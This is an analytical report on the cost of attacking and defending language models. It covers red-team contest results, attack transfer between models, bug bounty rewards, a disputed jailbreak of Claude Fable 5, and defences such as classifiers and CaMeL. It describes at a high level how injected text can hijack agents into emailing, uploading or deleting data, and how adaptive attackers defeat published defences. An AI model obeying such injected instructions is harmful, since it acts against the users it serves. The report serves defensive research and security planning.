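In 24 of the 37 scenarios in Dziemian and colleagues' main results, no entrant beat Opus 4.5. Entrants made 12,000 attempts against it, an average of about 320 per scenario. Even 320 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.9%, so these scenarios were not necessarily safe. But an attacker who needs a particular action from a particular agent cannot count on succeeding within 200 attempts.

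### Can anyone do it?

Anyone can enter Gray Swan's contests. In an announcement inviting newcomers, Gray Swan wrote that some of its best red-teamers had started with no formal background, and mentioned writers, lawyers and students. Other descriptions suggest more expertise. Forbes' *This AI Startup’s Army Of 15,000 Hackers Pressure Test Claude, GPT-5* calls the platform's users security professionals, and Zou and colleagues describe the entrants in the 2025 challenge as expert red-teamers. Several prize-winners in LLMail-Inject worked for security companies, including Trend Micro and SK Shieldus. These accounts are not surveys, so the proportion of amateurs is unknown.

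In the indirect injection contest, the top 50 of the 464 entrants accounted for about 88% of both attempts and successes. They averaged about 4,800 attempts and 150 successes each, compared with 79 attempts and 2.5 successes for the remaining entrants. Dziemian and colleagues infer that a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results.

The same figures suggest that persistence mattered a great deal. If the 50 most active people were also the 50 most successful, they succeeded about as often per attempt as everyone else. At one minute per attempt, each would have spent about 80 hours on the contest in three weeks. They may still have been more skilled if they chose harder targets.

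Skill is easier to see among the top finishers in the 2025 agent challenge. Five people tied for first place with 924 unique breaks each, so Gray Swan had to rank them by speed. With 44 scenarios and 22 models, a score of 924 probably means they had beaten every scenario on all but one model. Few people could have done this, even with unlimited time.

The earnings were modest for such rare ability. In a month-long contest, the top ten won between $2,555 and $9,262 each, together 31% of the prize fund. Kameron Bettridge, a security engineer at the games company Blizzard Entertainment, has earned $10,000 from Gray Swan's contests. According to Forbes, he entered more than 1,000 challenges in almost a year, so he made less than $10 for each. Regular entrants have had many chances to practise, since Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 19 public contests and 8.5 million red-teaming conversations.

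Any literate person can try a prose attack, and occasional entrants sometimes succeeded, but beating many models in many scenarios took unusual skill or persistence. A better test of the skill required would give novices a fixed amount of time, as Sperisen and colleagues did for software attacks.

AI models can now supply some of the skill an attacker lacks. Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks based on what had worked in their contest. Of these, 90 succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini and 10 against GPT-5.2. The attacks did not have to evade any detectors, but GPT-5.4 also had no chance to revise those that failed. Even one success in 50 may be enough for an attacker who doesn't have to write the attempts by hand. The attacks still depended on human skill, since GPT-5.4 was drawing on the work of hundreds of people.

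### Reusing an attack

Most of the attempts in these contests went into finding an attack, which is the fixed cost F. Once found, an attack worked far more often than those attempts did. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models they had originally beaten, the attacks worked at least half the time on the Claude and GPT models. Finding an attack on a robust model might therefore take 200 attempts, while each later success takes about two.

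Finished attacks also work on other models. Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 attacks from the 2025 challenge and tested them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. The models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios when given one attack per scenario, and most did so in close to 100% when given ten. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the same contest, Zou put the transfer rate between models at 15% to 50%.

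To measure how much better attacks transfer from robust models than from weak ones, Dziemian and colleagues ran their 2,679 attacks against every model in the indirect injection contest. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 44% to 81% of tries against the other models. Attacks on weak models rarely worked on strong ones. Attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL succeeded 0% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 1% against Claude Sonnet 4.5.

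The figures for Opus 4.5 probably overstate how well attacks transfer from a strong model. Entrants beat it in only about a third of the scenarios, and these may have been the easiest to attack on every model. Entrants could also adapt attacks that had worked on weaker models, so some of the 44 may be adaptations. With so few attacks, each percentage has a margin of error of up to about 15 points.

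Attacks developed against weak models can also succeed against stronger ones when the goal is less demanding. Entrants in LLMail-Inject developed their attacks against GPT-4o-mini and Phi-3, a small Microsoft model. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed them on other models, they succeeded 58% of the time on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini and 23% on GPT-5. In this test, an attack only had to make the assistant use its email tool. It did not have to evade a detector or hide anything from the user. Changing an attack's purpose also took little effort. After a language model rewrote the attacks for new goals, they made GPT-4o upload a file 28% of the time and delete calendar entries 45% of the time.

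A company that runs one of the weaker models can be vulnerable even if nobody has targeted that model, because an attack developed against the strongest model has a good chance of working on it. A company that runs the strongest model has more protection, because attacks developed on a free open-weight model seldom work on its agent. Attackers have to search on the strong model itself, where the developer may notice them and each success takes about 17 times as many attempts as on the weakest model.

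Defenders can also make attacks harder to reuse. Between the two rounds of LLMail-Inject, the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked the earlier attacks along with paraphrases of them. In the second round, no submission beat GPT-4o-mini when all the defences were active. The organisers made several changes at once, so it is unclear how much blocking the earlier attacks contributed.

### Capability and robustness

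More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. The correlation was -0.31, so more capable models were slightly more robust on average, but if there were no real link, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about 30% of the time (p = 0.3). With only 13 models, a correlation would have to be about 0.55 or stronger to pass the usual 5% threshold, so the contest was too small to rule out a moderate link.

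Individual models also differed in vulnerability in ways that capability does not explain. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. In the 2025 challenge, GPT-4.5 was about ten times as large as GPT-4o but about as vulnerable, with attack success rates of 2.6% and 2.4%. Within the Claude 4.5 family, the rate did fall as capability rose, from 1.3% for Haiku to 1.0% for Sonnet and 0.5% for Opus.

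Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general capability. Large differences between developers remained in 2026. That July, the research organisation FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that the estimated cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models varied more than a hundredfold.

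## What do bug bounties pay for prose attacks, and what do the prices show?

OpenAI offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats its biology safeguards, and Google pays up to $30,000 for an attack that turns one of its AI products against a user. These rewards far exceed the few dollars of prize money per success in the contests, but are far below the $2 million Apple offers for its most valued exploit chain. Most jailbreaks and many prompt injections earn nothing. Companies mainly pay for harm they can confirm and fix, so a reward is weak evidence of how much work an attack took.

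### Rewards and exclusions

In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems that do not count as ordinary security flaws. It covers prompt injections that make someone else's agent take a harmful action or leak sensitive information, provided the attack works at least half the time. It excludes jailbreaks, including those that only produce rude language or facts anyone could find with a search engine. The announcement did not include payment amounts.

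Google's AI bug bounty programme, which opened in October 2025, pays for attacks that alter a victim's account or leak private data, but not for those that merely change what a model writes. Press reports seem to disagree about prompt injection. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injections and jailbreaks as out of scope, whereas heise online's *Google* reports that some prompt injections qualify. Google pays up to $20,000 for altering a victim's account or data through a flagship product such as Search or the Gemini app, and up to $15,000 for stealing sensitive data. Bonuses can raise the top reward to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

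Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* offers $250 to $30,000 for flaws in the consumer version of Copilot. Prompt injection, which Microsoft classes as "inference manipulation", earns at most $8,000, the same maximum as cross-site scripting, a common website flaw. Code injection earns up to $30,000. A prompt injection that exposes other people's data might earn up to $12,000 as information disclosure, because Microsoft pays the highest award for which a report qualifies. It usually pays nothing for an injection that affects only the attacker or reveals Copilot's hidden instructions. A separate programme for Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works with a company's email and documents, ran for only a month in early 2026 and was open only to participants in a Microsoft hacking event.

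The highest rewards for jailbreaks are for universal ones. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a safeguard it had not yet released, and in 2025 it raised this to $25,000 for a similar test. Anthropic now has a standing programme on HackerOne, which runs bounties for other companies. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a universal biology jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000. Participants have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement, so outsiders may never learn how many succeed.

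| Programme | What qualifies | Top reward announced | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety | Injections that hijack another person's agent at least 50% of the time | Not stated | Jailbreaks |
| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks | $50,000 | Narrow jailbreaks, though partial success may earn a smaller award |
| Anthropic, model safety | Universal jailbreaks | $25,000 in 2025 | Narrow jailbreaks |
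| Google, AI products | Attacks that alter a victim's account or leak private data | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | Attacks that only change what the model writes |
| Microsoft, Copilot | Injections that affect other users' security | $8,000 as inference manipulation | Injections that affect only the attacker |

### What companies have paid

Typical payments are much lower than these maximums. In the first year of its AI bounties, Google (2025) received over 150 reports and paid over $55,000, or about $370 per report. One report in six led to an important improvement. Google also held a live event on language-model products, where it received 35 reports and paid over $87,000, or about $2,500 per report.

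Google's later events allow a fairer comparison between AI and conventional flaws, because the same company invited the hunters and set the rewards. *VRP 2025 Year in Review* records more than 70 reports and $400,000 in rewards at an AI event in April 2025, or about $5,700 per report. A cloud computing event two months later produced 130 reports and $1.6 million in rewards, or about $12,300 per report. Google paid a little under half as much for an AI report as for a cloud report. Some of the AI reports may have involved conventional flaws too, since Google counts any issue as an AI issue if interaction with a generative model is an integral part of it.

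AI flaws accounted for about 5% of Google's bounty spending in 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025* puts the AI total at over $890,000, compared with $3.7 million for the Chrome browser and $3.5 million for cloud services. Google paid much of the AI money after launching its new programme in October. Announcing the programme in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) reported that Google had paid over $430,000 in total for AI flaws up to then. The new programme soon paid another $350,000, according to TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025*, or $390,000, according to heise online. Clearer rules and a single reward table probably attracted more reports, since prose attacks are unlikely to have become so much harder within a few months.

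Microsoft pays at most $8,000 for inference manipulation, which means manipulating Copilot's answers. That is about what it pays for an average report across all its products. *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that the company paid over $20 million for 2,531 eligible reports in the year to June 2026, an average of about $7,900. Microsoft offers up to $100,000 for flaws in its cloud services and $250,000 for flaws in products that customers run themselves.

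HackerOne's figures suggest that reports of prose attacks are growing quickly, although the company sells bounty programmes and benefits from that impression. *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (2026), a blog post on tianpan.co, gives HackerOne figures for 2025 in which valid AI reports rose by 210%, prompt injection findings by 540% and the number of programmes that cover AI by 270%. If all three figures cover the same period, valid AI reports per programme fell by about 16%, while prompt injection findings per programme rose by about 73%. These percentages do not measure how much the hunters earned, or whether the attacks became easier to find.

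### From price to cost

A reward limits how much work an attack is worth. Suppose a hunter could earn $50 an hour elsewhere. A $50,000 reward then justifies up to 1,000 hours of work if success is certain, but only 100 hours if the chance of success is one in ten. The hunter also risks someone else reporting the same flaw first. A successful hunter may have worked far fewer hours than the reward would justify.

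Buyers also change their prices for reasons unrelated to difficulty. When OpenAI doubled its biology reward, the increase applied to GPT-5.5 as well as the newer GPT-5.6, though GPT-5.5 had probably not become twice as hard to jailbreak. OpenAI may have wanted more people to try, or it may have learned from earlier testing that $25,000 was too little. Microsoft offered a bonus for prompt injections only during a live hacking event, so the same attack could earn less afterward.

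A low reward can mean that an attack is easy, that it does little harm or that the buyer has little interest in it. The site tianpan.co estimates that people post thousands of narrow jailbreaks on social media for free every week, which is some evidence that they are easy. OpenAI excludes rude language because it does little harm, even though getting a well-defended model to swear might take hours.

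Even a difficult and harmful attack can earn nothing if it counts as a duplicate. Microsoft usually pays nothing for a flaw that other researchers have already reported, or for a type of flaw for which it is investigating a broad fix. This makes sense for Microsoft, which learns little from another example, but attackers can keep using a known weakness until it is fixed. Prose attacks are especially likely to count as duplicates if many wordings exploit the same weakness.

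The cost of finding flaws affects rewards when cheap discoveries lead to a flood of reports. In 2026 Google cut its base reward for memory flaws in Chrome to $500 after AI tools caused a surge in reports, and some rewards are now a tenth of what they were (SecurityWeek, *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*). It also raised its top reward for breaking into a Pixel phone from $1 million to $1.5 million, and gave priority to flaws that are harder for AI tools to detect. A drop in the reward for one kind of flaw, while the rules and the harm stay the same, is therefore better evidence of a falling cost than a low reward alone. No such record exists yet for prose attacks, because companies have kept changing what they will pay for.

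### When is an unreliable attack a flaw?

A bug hunter can usually show that a conventional program violates its specification, but an AI assistant may have no specification beyond answering helpfully. As tianpan.co points out, a bad answer may be something the model has always done, may not recur on a second attempt, and may be impossible for the company to fix. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) notes that this variability makes AI flaws harder to classify, report and repair.

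OpenAI's 50% threshold settles the matter by rule, but it excludes attacks a criminal would find useful. An injection that works 10% of the time earns no bounty, yet an attacker who sends it to 20 similar agents has an 88% chance of at least one success if the attempts are independent. The threshold limits the number of reports OpenAI has to investigate, but it is a poor guide to which attacks are worth making.

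Checking whether an attack meets the success threshold also takes work. If a reviewer ran an attack ten times and required five successes, an attack that works 60% of the time would fail about 17% of the time, and one that works 40% of the time would pass about 37% of the time. Requiring 50 successes in 100 runs would reduce each error rate to less than 3%, but someone would have to pay for the extra runs and judge the results.

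Companies also consider whether they can fix what a report describes. OpenAI may reward flaws outside its listed categories if they offer a direct path to harm and the company can take a specific step to fix them. Google asks people to report harmful content through a feedback button in the product instead of its bounty programme. Kotsovinos and Flynn explain that the button records the model version and the user's context, which Google's staff need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. A jailbreak may therefore earn nothing because fixing it takes months of training rather than a patch.

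### Claude Fable 5, June and July 2026

The release of Claude Fable 5 shows how much can depend on what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic launched it on June 9, 2026, as the first Mythos-class model for general use. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which went only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 has additional safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers. When a classifier detects a risky request about hacking or biology, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

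Before the launch, an external bug bounty found no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing, according to Anthropic's launch post, as quoted by ITPro. Quartz (2026) reports that the US government, AISI and private testers also found none, and that the testing took thousands of hours in total.

That record puts a rough lower limit on the cost of a universal jailbreak. If testers had the same chance of finding one in each hour, 1,000 hours without success would imply, with 95% confidence, that finding one takes at least about 330 hours on average. At $50 an hour, that is about $17,000 of labour. A more skilled attacker might need less time, but the true average could be many times higher.

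Within days of Fable 5's launch, a hacker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator announced a jailbreak. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that the model had not produced some of the published answers, and that the others contained only general, publicly available information. It also argued that getting past the model's own refusals does not disable the separate classifiers. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), however, described the restriction on cyberattacks as bypassed.

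The two sides were partly using different definitions of a jailbreak. Anthropic wanted evidence of meaningful help with a serious attack, while others counted any answer that the safeguards should have prevented. The security firm 0DIN used a broader test than Anthropic's. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reported that 11 previously known jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 on its first day, compared with 91 for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. Fable 5 was therefore much more resistant to known attacks, though its true figure may be higher because the suspension of access cut 0DIN's testing short.

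On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

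Hall attributed the suspension to a single viral jailbreak, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a different jailbreak, found by researchers at Amazon. It led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic reported that less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost nothing new. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, though it named the models it had tested.

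The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding. The company reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong. A finding with little value to an attacker had taken Anthropic's most expensive model off the market for almost three weeks, a kind of loss that the bounty price of a jailbreak does not include.

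### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

After access returned, Anthropic published a draft severity scale, developed with partners in Project Glasswing, so that companies and governments could describe jailbreaks in the same terms. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Anthropic also opened a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, without announcing a reward.

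Assessors add up four scores. Capability gain measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, and breadth measures how many kinds of attack it helps with. Ease of weaponisation measures how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack, and discoverability measures how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. The total sets a minimum level, which assessors may raise if the formula underestimates the danger. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops at CJS-0.

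Discoverability and ease of weaponisation correspond roughly to the attacker's costs. A technique that takes months of specialist work to find has a high fixed cost F and a low discoverability score. One that rarely works has a low p and is harder to weaponise. Capability gain and breadth describe what the attacker gets in return. An expensive jailbreak that unlocks many dangerous abilities can therefore be rated higher than a cheap one that achieves nothing.

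Capability gain also depends on the date. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that helps a model find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, this jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would rate CJS-0, even if it took just as much work. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind the best closed models, many cyber jailbreaks could stop being severe within a year, even if nobody fixes them.

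By Anthropic's account of its tests, the finding that led to the suspension of Fable 5 would probably rate CJS-0. Critics could reasonably object that the developer helped write the scale and supplied the comparison. The result depends heavily on which other models the assessors choose and how hard they try to get the same answer from them. An independent assessor could reduce this problem by repeating the tests.

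The draft scale covers jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Prompt injections can often be rated with the older Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use for conventional flaws and which considers effects such as the loss of confidential data. Intigriti, another company that runs bounties, argues that CVSS works when an injection makes a customer-service chatbot reveal someone else's order, but not for biased or misleading answers, whose harm is not technical. Google and Microsoft likewise pay most for a prompt injection when its consequences resemble those of a software exploit.

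## What does it cost to defend against prose attacks?

A filter that screens conversations for dangerous requests can add as little as 1% to the cost of running a large model. Protecting an agent is usually a much larger burden. One of the strictest designs makes tasks take roughly ten times as long and can leave an extra fifth of them unfinished. None of these defences removes the underlying weakness, so developers have to keep running them for as long as the system is in use.

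### Patching and retraining

When someone reports a flaw in a conventional program, a programmer can usually trace it to particular lines, change them and run the exploit again. If the fix is correct, the exploit fails on every patched copy. Engineers can also remove whole classes of flaw, as they did for SQL injection with parameterised queries. David C gives another example, a feature of ARM processors that tags each part of memory with its purpose and enforces the separation.

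A developer can't stop a language model from obeying a stranger's email by fixing a line of code, because the model's tendency to follow instructions is spread across billions of numerical weights set during training. The model would be useless without that tendency, so the developer instead trains it to ignore instructions from the wrong people, using examples of attacks and the right responses to them. This training changes weights throughout the model and may affect how it handles harmless text, so the developer has to test the whole product again.

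Testing a retrained model also takes more work than testing a patch, because the result is a probability. To be 95% confident that an attack now works less than 0.1% of the time, a tester must see it fail about 3,000 times in a row, since 0.999 to the power of 3,000 is about 5%. At five cents a run, that costs $150 for one wording of one attack in one scenario.

David C compares a language model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that an outsider tricks into misusing powers the outsider lacks. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable". OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), about a browser with an agent that can click and type for the user, likens prompt injection to online scams and similarly calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Six months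 later, Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the security organisation OWASP, told a conference that the problem remained unsolved, according to Poireault's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026).

### Updating everyone at once

A hosted model runs on its developer's computers, so the developer can replace it, or the filter around it, for every user at once. This is a large advantage over makers of conventional software, whose patches protect only the people who install them. The campaign GreyNoise analysed, for instance, relied on flaws that were already public.

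OpenAI's own testing found a new class of attacks on Atlas, and the company gave every Atlas user a model trained to resist them before it announced the finding. Filters can be even easier to update, because one filter can protect several models. Anthropic tested four of its models in a browser against an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts per environment. The company's old safeguards reduced the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, but its improved safeguards reduced it to 1.4%. With the new safeguards, the rates for the other three models fell from between 12.0% and 13.8% to between 1.9% and 2.4%.

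Central updates do not reach copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded. A company that has built its own agent on a hosted model may also put off moving to a new version until it has checked that everything still works.

Even a complete fix for a security flaw can take years to spread. According to David C, people first described SQL injection in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and it took a decade of breaches before better defaults made the flaw rare. Developers can deliver fixes for prose attacks much faster, but so far those fixes have been only partial.

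### Training against attacks

To train a model against attacks, a developer collects attacks that work, rewards the model for continuing the user's task when it encounters them, and then looks for new attacks that work on the improved model. OpenAI has automated much of this search. It used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the Atlas agent, rewarding it for attacks that succeeded. The attacking model can test attacks in a simulator and read the target's private reasoning. Outside attackers can't see that reasoning, so they learn less from each failure.

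The trained model costs no more to run than before, so almost all the expense is up front. OpenAI's announcement gives no figure for it. If a round of training cost $5 million and protected 100 million users, it would cost five cents per user. A small company training its own model would spread the cost over far fewer users.

Training a model on more attacks does not always produce a better defence. Zorz describes an experiment in which researchers from universities in Canada, China and Sweden used two automated tools to attack a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen. The most successful attack hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, and the other copy in 11 of 40.

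A difference of eight tasks could be partly chance, but the larger collection also gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups the researchers tried. They chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them, so the rates overstate the risk in everyday use. The researchers think the tools mostly reworded a few techniques. If so, a developer who pays for each working attack may be paying for the same few techniques thousands of times.

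The researchers then built PIPETTE, a system that gives the attacking tool an extra reward for using a new technique and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. On AgentDojo, a public test of everyday agent tasks, ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who revised their text over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to four of the 40 difficult tasks. The agent remained as useful, completing about 63 of 97 harmless tasks compared with 60 before.

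Defences often do much worse against adaptive attacks than against ready-made ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past twelve published defences. Their success rates were above 90% against most of them, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for most.

### Content lost to injection defences

A model can also resist an injected instruction by skipping the text that contains it. *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, measured how often this happens. The researchers built 1,168 examples of translation, editing, extraction and counting tasks. In each, they planted an instruction containing information the task needed, so the output showed whether the model had obeyed the instruction, handled it as data or ignored it.

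The planted text hijacked an undefended Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, in 574 examples. After a form of training called SecAlign, the model correctly treated the text as data in 54% of those examples and dropped it in 37%. With DefensiveTokens, which adds a few special tokens to the input, it treated the text correctly in only 27% and dropped it in 60%. Both defences scored about 99% on security, so a buyer comparing only security scores would think them equally good.

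Suppose a company's agent edits 10,000 documents a month and 1% of them contain a sentence that reads like an instruction. At the 46% content preservation measured for DefensiveTokens on Llama, 54 of those 100 documents would come back with something missing. If someone noticed the gaps, repairing them at ten minutes per document would take nine hours a month. An agent that pays invoices might be right to ignore the same sentences, since a missed detail could cost less than a fraudulent payment.

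The further training recovered most of the dropped content in editing tasks even though it included no editing examples, so the improvement carried over from the other kinds of task.

### Filters on input and output

Anthropic trains its filters against universal jailbreaks, called Constitutional Classifiers, on artificial examples generated from a written "constitution" of what is allowed. In the first version, one classifier checked the user's prompt and another checked the answer as the model produced it. Anthropic reports that this reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

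*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which saves money by using very little computation to check most conversations. The protected model already produces internal numbers as it writes, and a probe runs a simple calculation on them to look for signs of dangerous content. For one open-weight model, the researchers estimated that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion, or over 20,000 times as many.

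The probe sends suspicious exchanges to a larger, more expensive classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block them. Because a suspicious exchange gets a second check instead of an immediate refusal, the probe can raise many false alarms without annoying users. In a month of real traffic, it sent only about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier.

The new system used 3.5% as much computing as the older one. If the older one added 23.7% to the model's computing, the new one adds about 0.8%, close to Anthropic's estimate of roughly 1%.

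The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic compares the new rate of 0.05% with the old 0.38% and reports a fall of 87%. But the 0.38% was an increase in refusals in a small sample, while the 0.05% is the share of all queries in a month that the system flagged, and some of those flagged queries may have been real attacks. When Cunningham and colleagues compared the systems on production traffic, the older design refused 0.073% of queries and the new one 0.050%, a fall of about a third. Two intermediate designs refused even fewer, at 0.036% and 0.038%. The successor's main advantage is therefore that it needs less computing power.

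Anthropic also had to pay for testing. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the new system, which would cost about $87,000 at $50 an hour. In 198,000 attempts they found one serious weakness, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. If the new system had serious weaknesses at the same rate as the older one, they would have expected to find 3.7, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The new system is probably harder to beat, but one round of testing is not enough to be sure. Experts working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for one of the intermediate designs, using automated tools and substantial effort.

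### The yearly bill for a filter

Let B be a company's yearly computing bill, r the share that the filter adds, N the number of harmless conversations, f the share wrongly refused and h the cost of each wrong refusal. The filter then costs

B r + N f h

a year. Suppose the company spends $10 million on computing, handles 100 million harmless conversations and loses $1 in support and goodwill for each wrong refusal. With the first version of the filter, the computing costs $2.37 million and the refusals cost $380,000, for a total of $2.75 million. With the successor, the computing costs $100,000 and the refusals $50,000, for a total of $150,000.

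If users make 10,000 jailbreak attempts a year and the filter reduces the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, it prevents 8,160 successful jailbreaks. Preventing each one costs about $337 with the first version of the filter and $18 with its successor, provided the successor blocks at least as many. With ten times as many attempts, these figures would fall to about $34 and $2, because most of the filter's cost does not depend on the number of attacks. $18 is a good price for stopping a jailbreak that would have helped someone make a biological weapon, but not one that would only have produced a rude answer.

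The 1% estimate applies to Claude Opus 4, a large model that is expensive to run. The second classifier costs about the same whatever model it protects, so it would add about 5% to the cost of running a model that is a fifth as expensive.

### Checks before an action

A developer can also limit harm by adding a check before an agent acts. The simplest check is to ask the user, as Atlas is designed to do before it completes a purchase or sends an email. This needs almost no computing but takes people's time. If 1,000 employees each approve 20 actions a day and spend ten seconds on each, they spend about 56 hours a day in total, which costs their employer about $2,800 at $50 an hour. People who have to approve so many actions may also stop reading them. Poireault reported that Fogel warned that manual review can fail with agents, and that lists of permitted commands sometimes made attacks easier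 because the agent already had approval for the commands the attacker needed.

Automated checks instead add computing and delay. The defence in *AgentSentry* (2026) replays parts of a task under controlled conditions to check whether outside text is steering the agent. On 97 harmless tasks, it raised the average time from 17 to 38 seconds and average token use from 4,654 to 11,698. A company using it would pay about two and a half times as much for every task, even if only one in 10,000 contained an attack. *AttriGuard* (2026) describes a check on what caused each tool call. Running with this check took about three times as long as running without a defence.

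Permission rules can be much faster. Progent, which limits the actions an agent may take, increased running time by only about 20% in *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026). But rules that are too narrow also block legitimate work. In *INFUSE* (2026), Progent cut the number of completed tasks by 64% to 75% on three of the four models for which the researchers measured it. They had adapted Progent to agents that use a command line and limit their conclusion to that version.

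Monitoring an agent's programs without consulting a language model also saves time. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) presents Argus, which does this from within the operating system. Argus took about 21 milliseconds to attach at the start of a session, and it reduced task completion by an average of 0.7 percentage points across four models. When it intervenes, it stops a single process or connection, so the agent can often finish the task another way. Monitoring at this level may still miss some attacks, because an email to the wrong person can look much like an email to the right one.

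### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

With a filter or a check, the model that reads a stranger's text still decides what to do next. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, 2025) introduced CaMeL, which gives these two jobs to separate models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the notes from a meeting and send a summary to a colleague. One model sees only the request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, has them summarised and sends the summary. A second model reads the notes and writes the summary but has no tools that could send anything.

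An interpreter then runs the program. It tracks where each piece of data came from and can refuse an action that breaks the organisation's security policy. Text in the notes can influence the wording of the summary or which branch of the program runs, but it cannot add a new step. This design is much closer to a parameterised query than a filter is, because it doesn't rely on a model recognising an attack.

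The drawback is that the first model has to plan everything before it sees any data, so it can't change the plan if a document contains something unexpected. It also has to know the exact format of each tool's results in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these formats to the tool descriptions, which they consider a modest, one-off job. They ran CaMeL without security policies, so their results don't include the work of writing policies or the legitimate actions that policies would block.

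CaMeL reduced the completion rate on 112 multi-step professional tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, perhaps because better models write better plans. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* reports a similar loss for GPT-5.1, which completed 98.4% of tasks undefended and 77.0% with CaMeL.

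CaMeL is also slow, averaging 165 seconds per task with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 105 seconds with Llama 3.3 70B in *AttriGuard*'s tests. The paper describes this as one to two orders of magnitude slower than no defence, but its other figures imply that CaMeL takes roughly 8 to 15 times as long. The table compares CaMeL with the other agent defences, including Tool-Guard and DRIFT, two more systems that *Think Twice Before You Act* measured. All the figures come from AgentDojo, but with different models and set-ups, so small differences mean little.

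| Defence | Running time compared with no defence |
|---|---|
| Progent | 1.2 times |
| AgentSentry | 2.2 times |
| AttriGuard | about 3 times |
| Tool-Guard | 3.7 times |
| DRIFT | 7.3 times |
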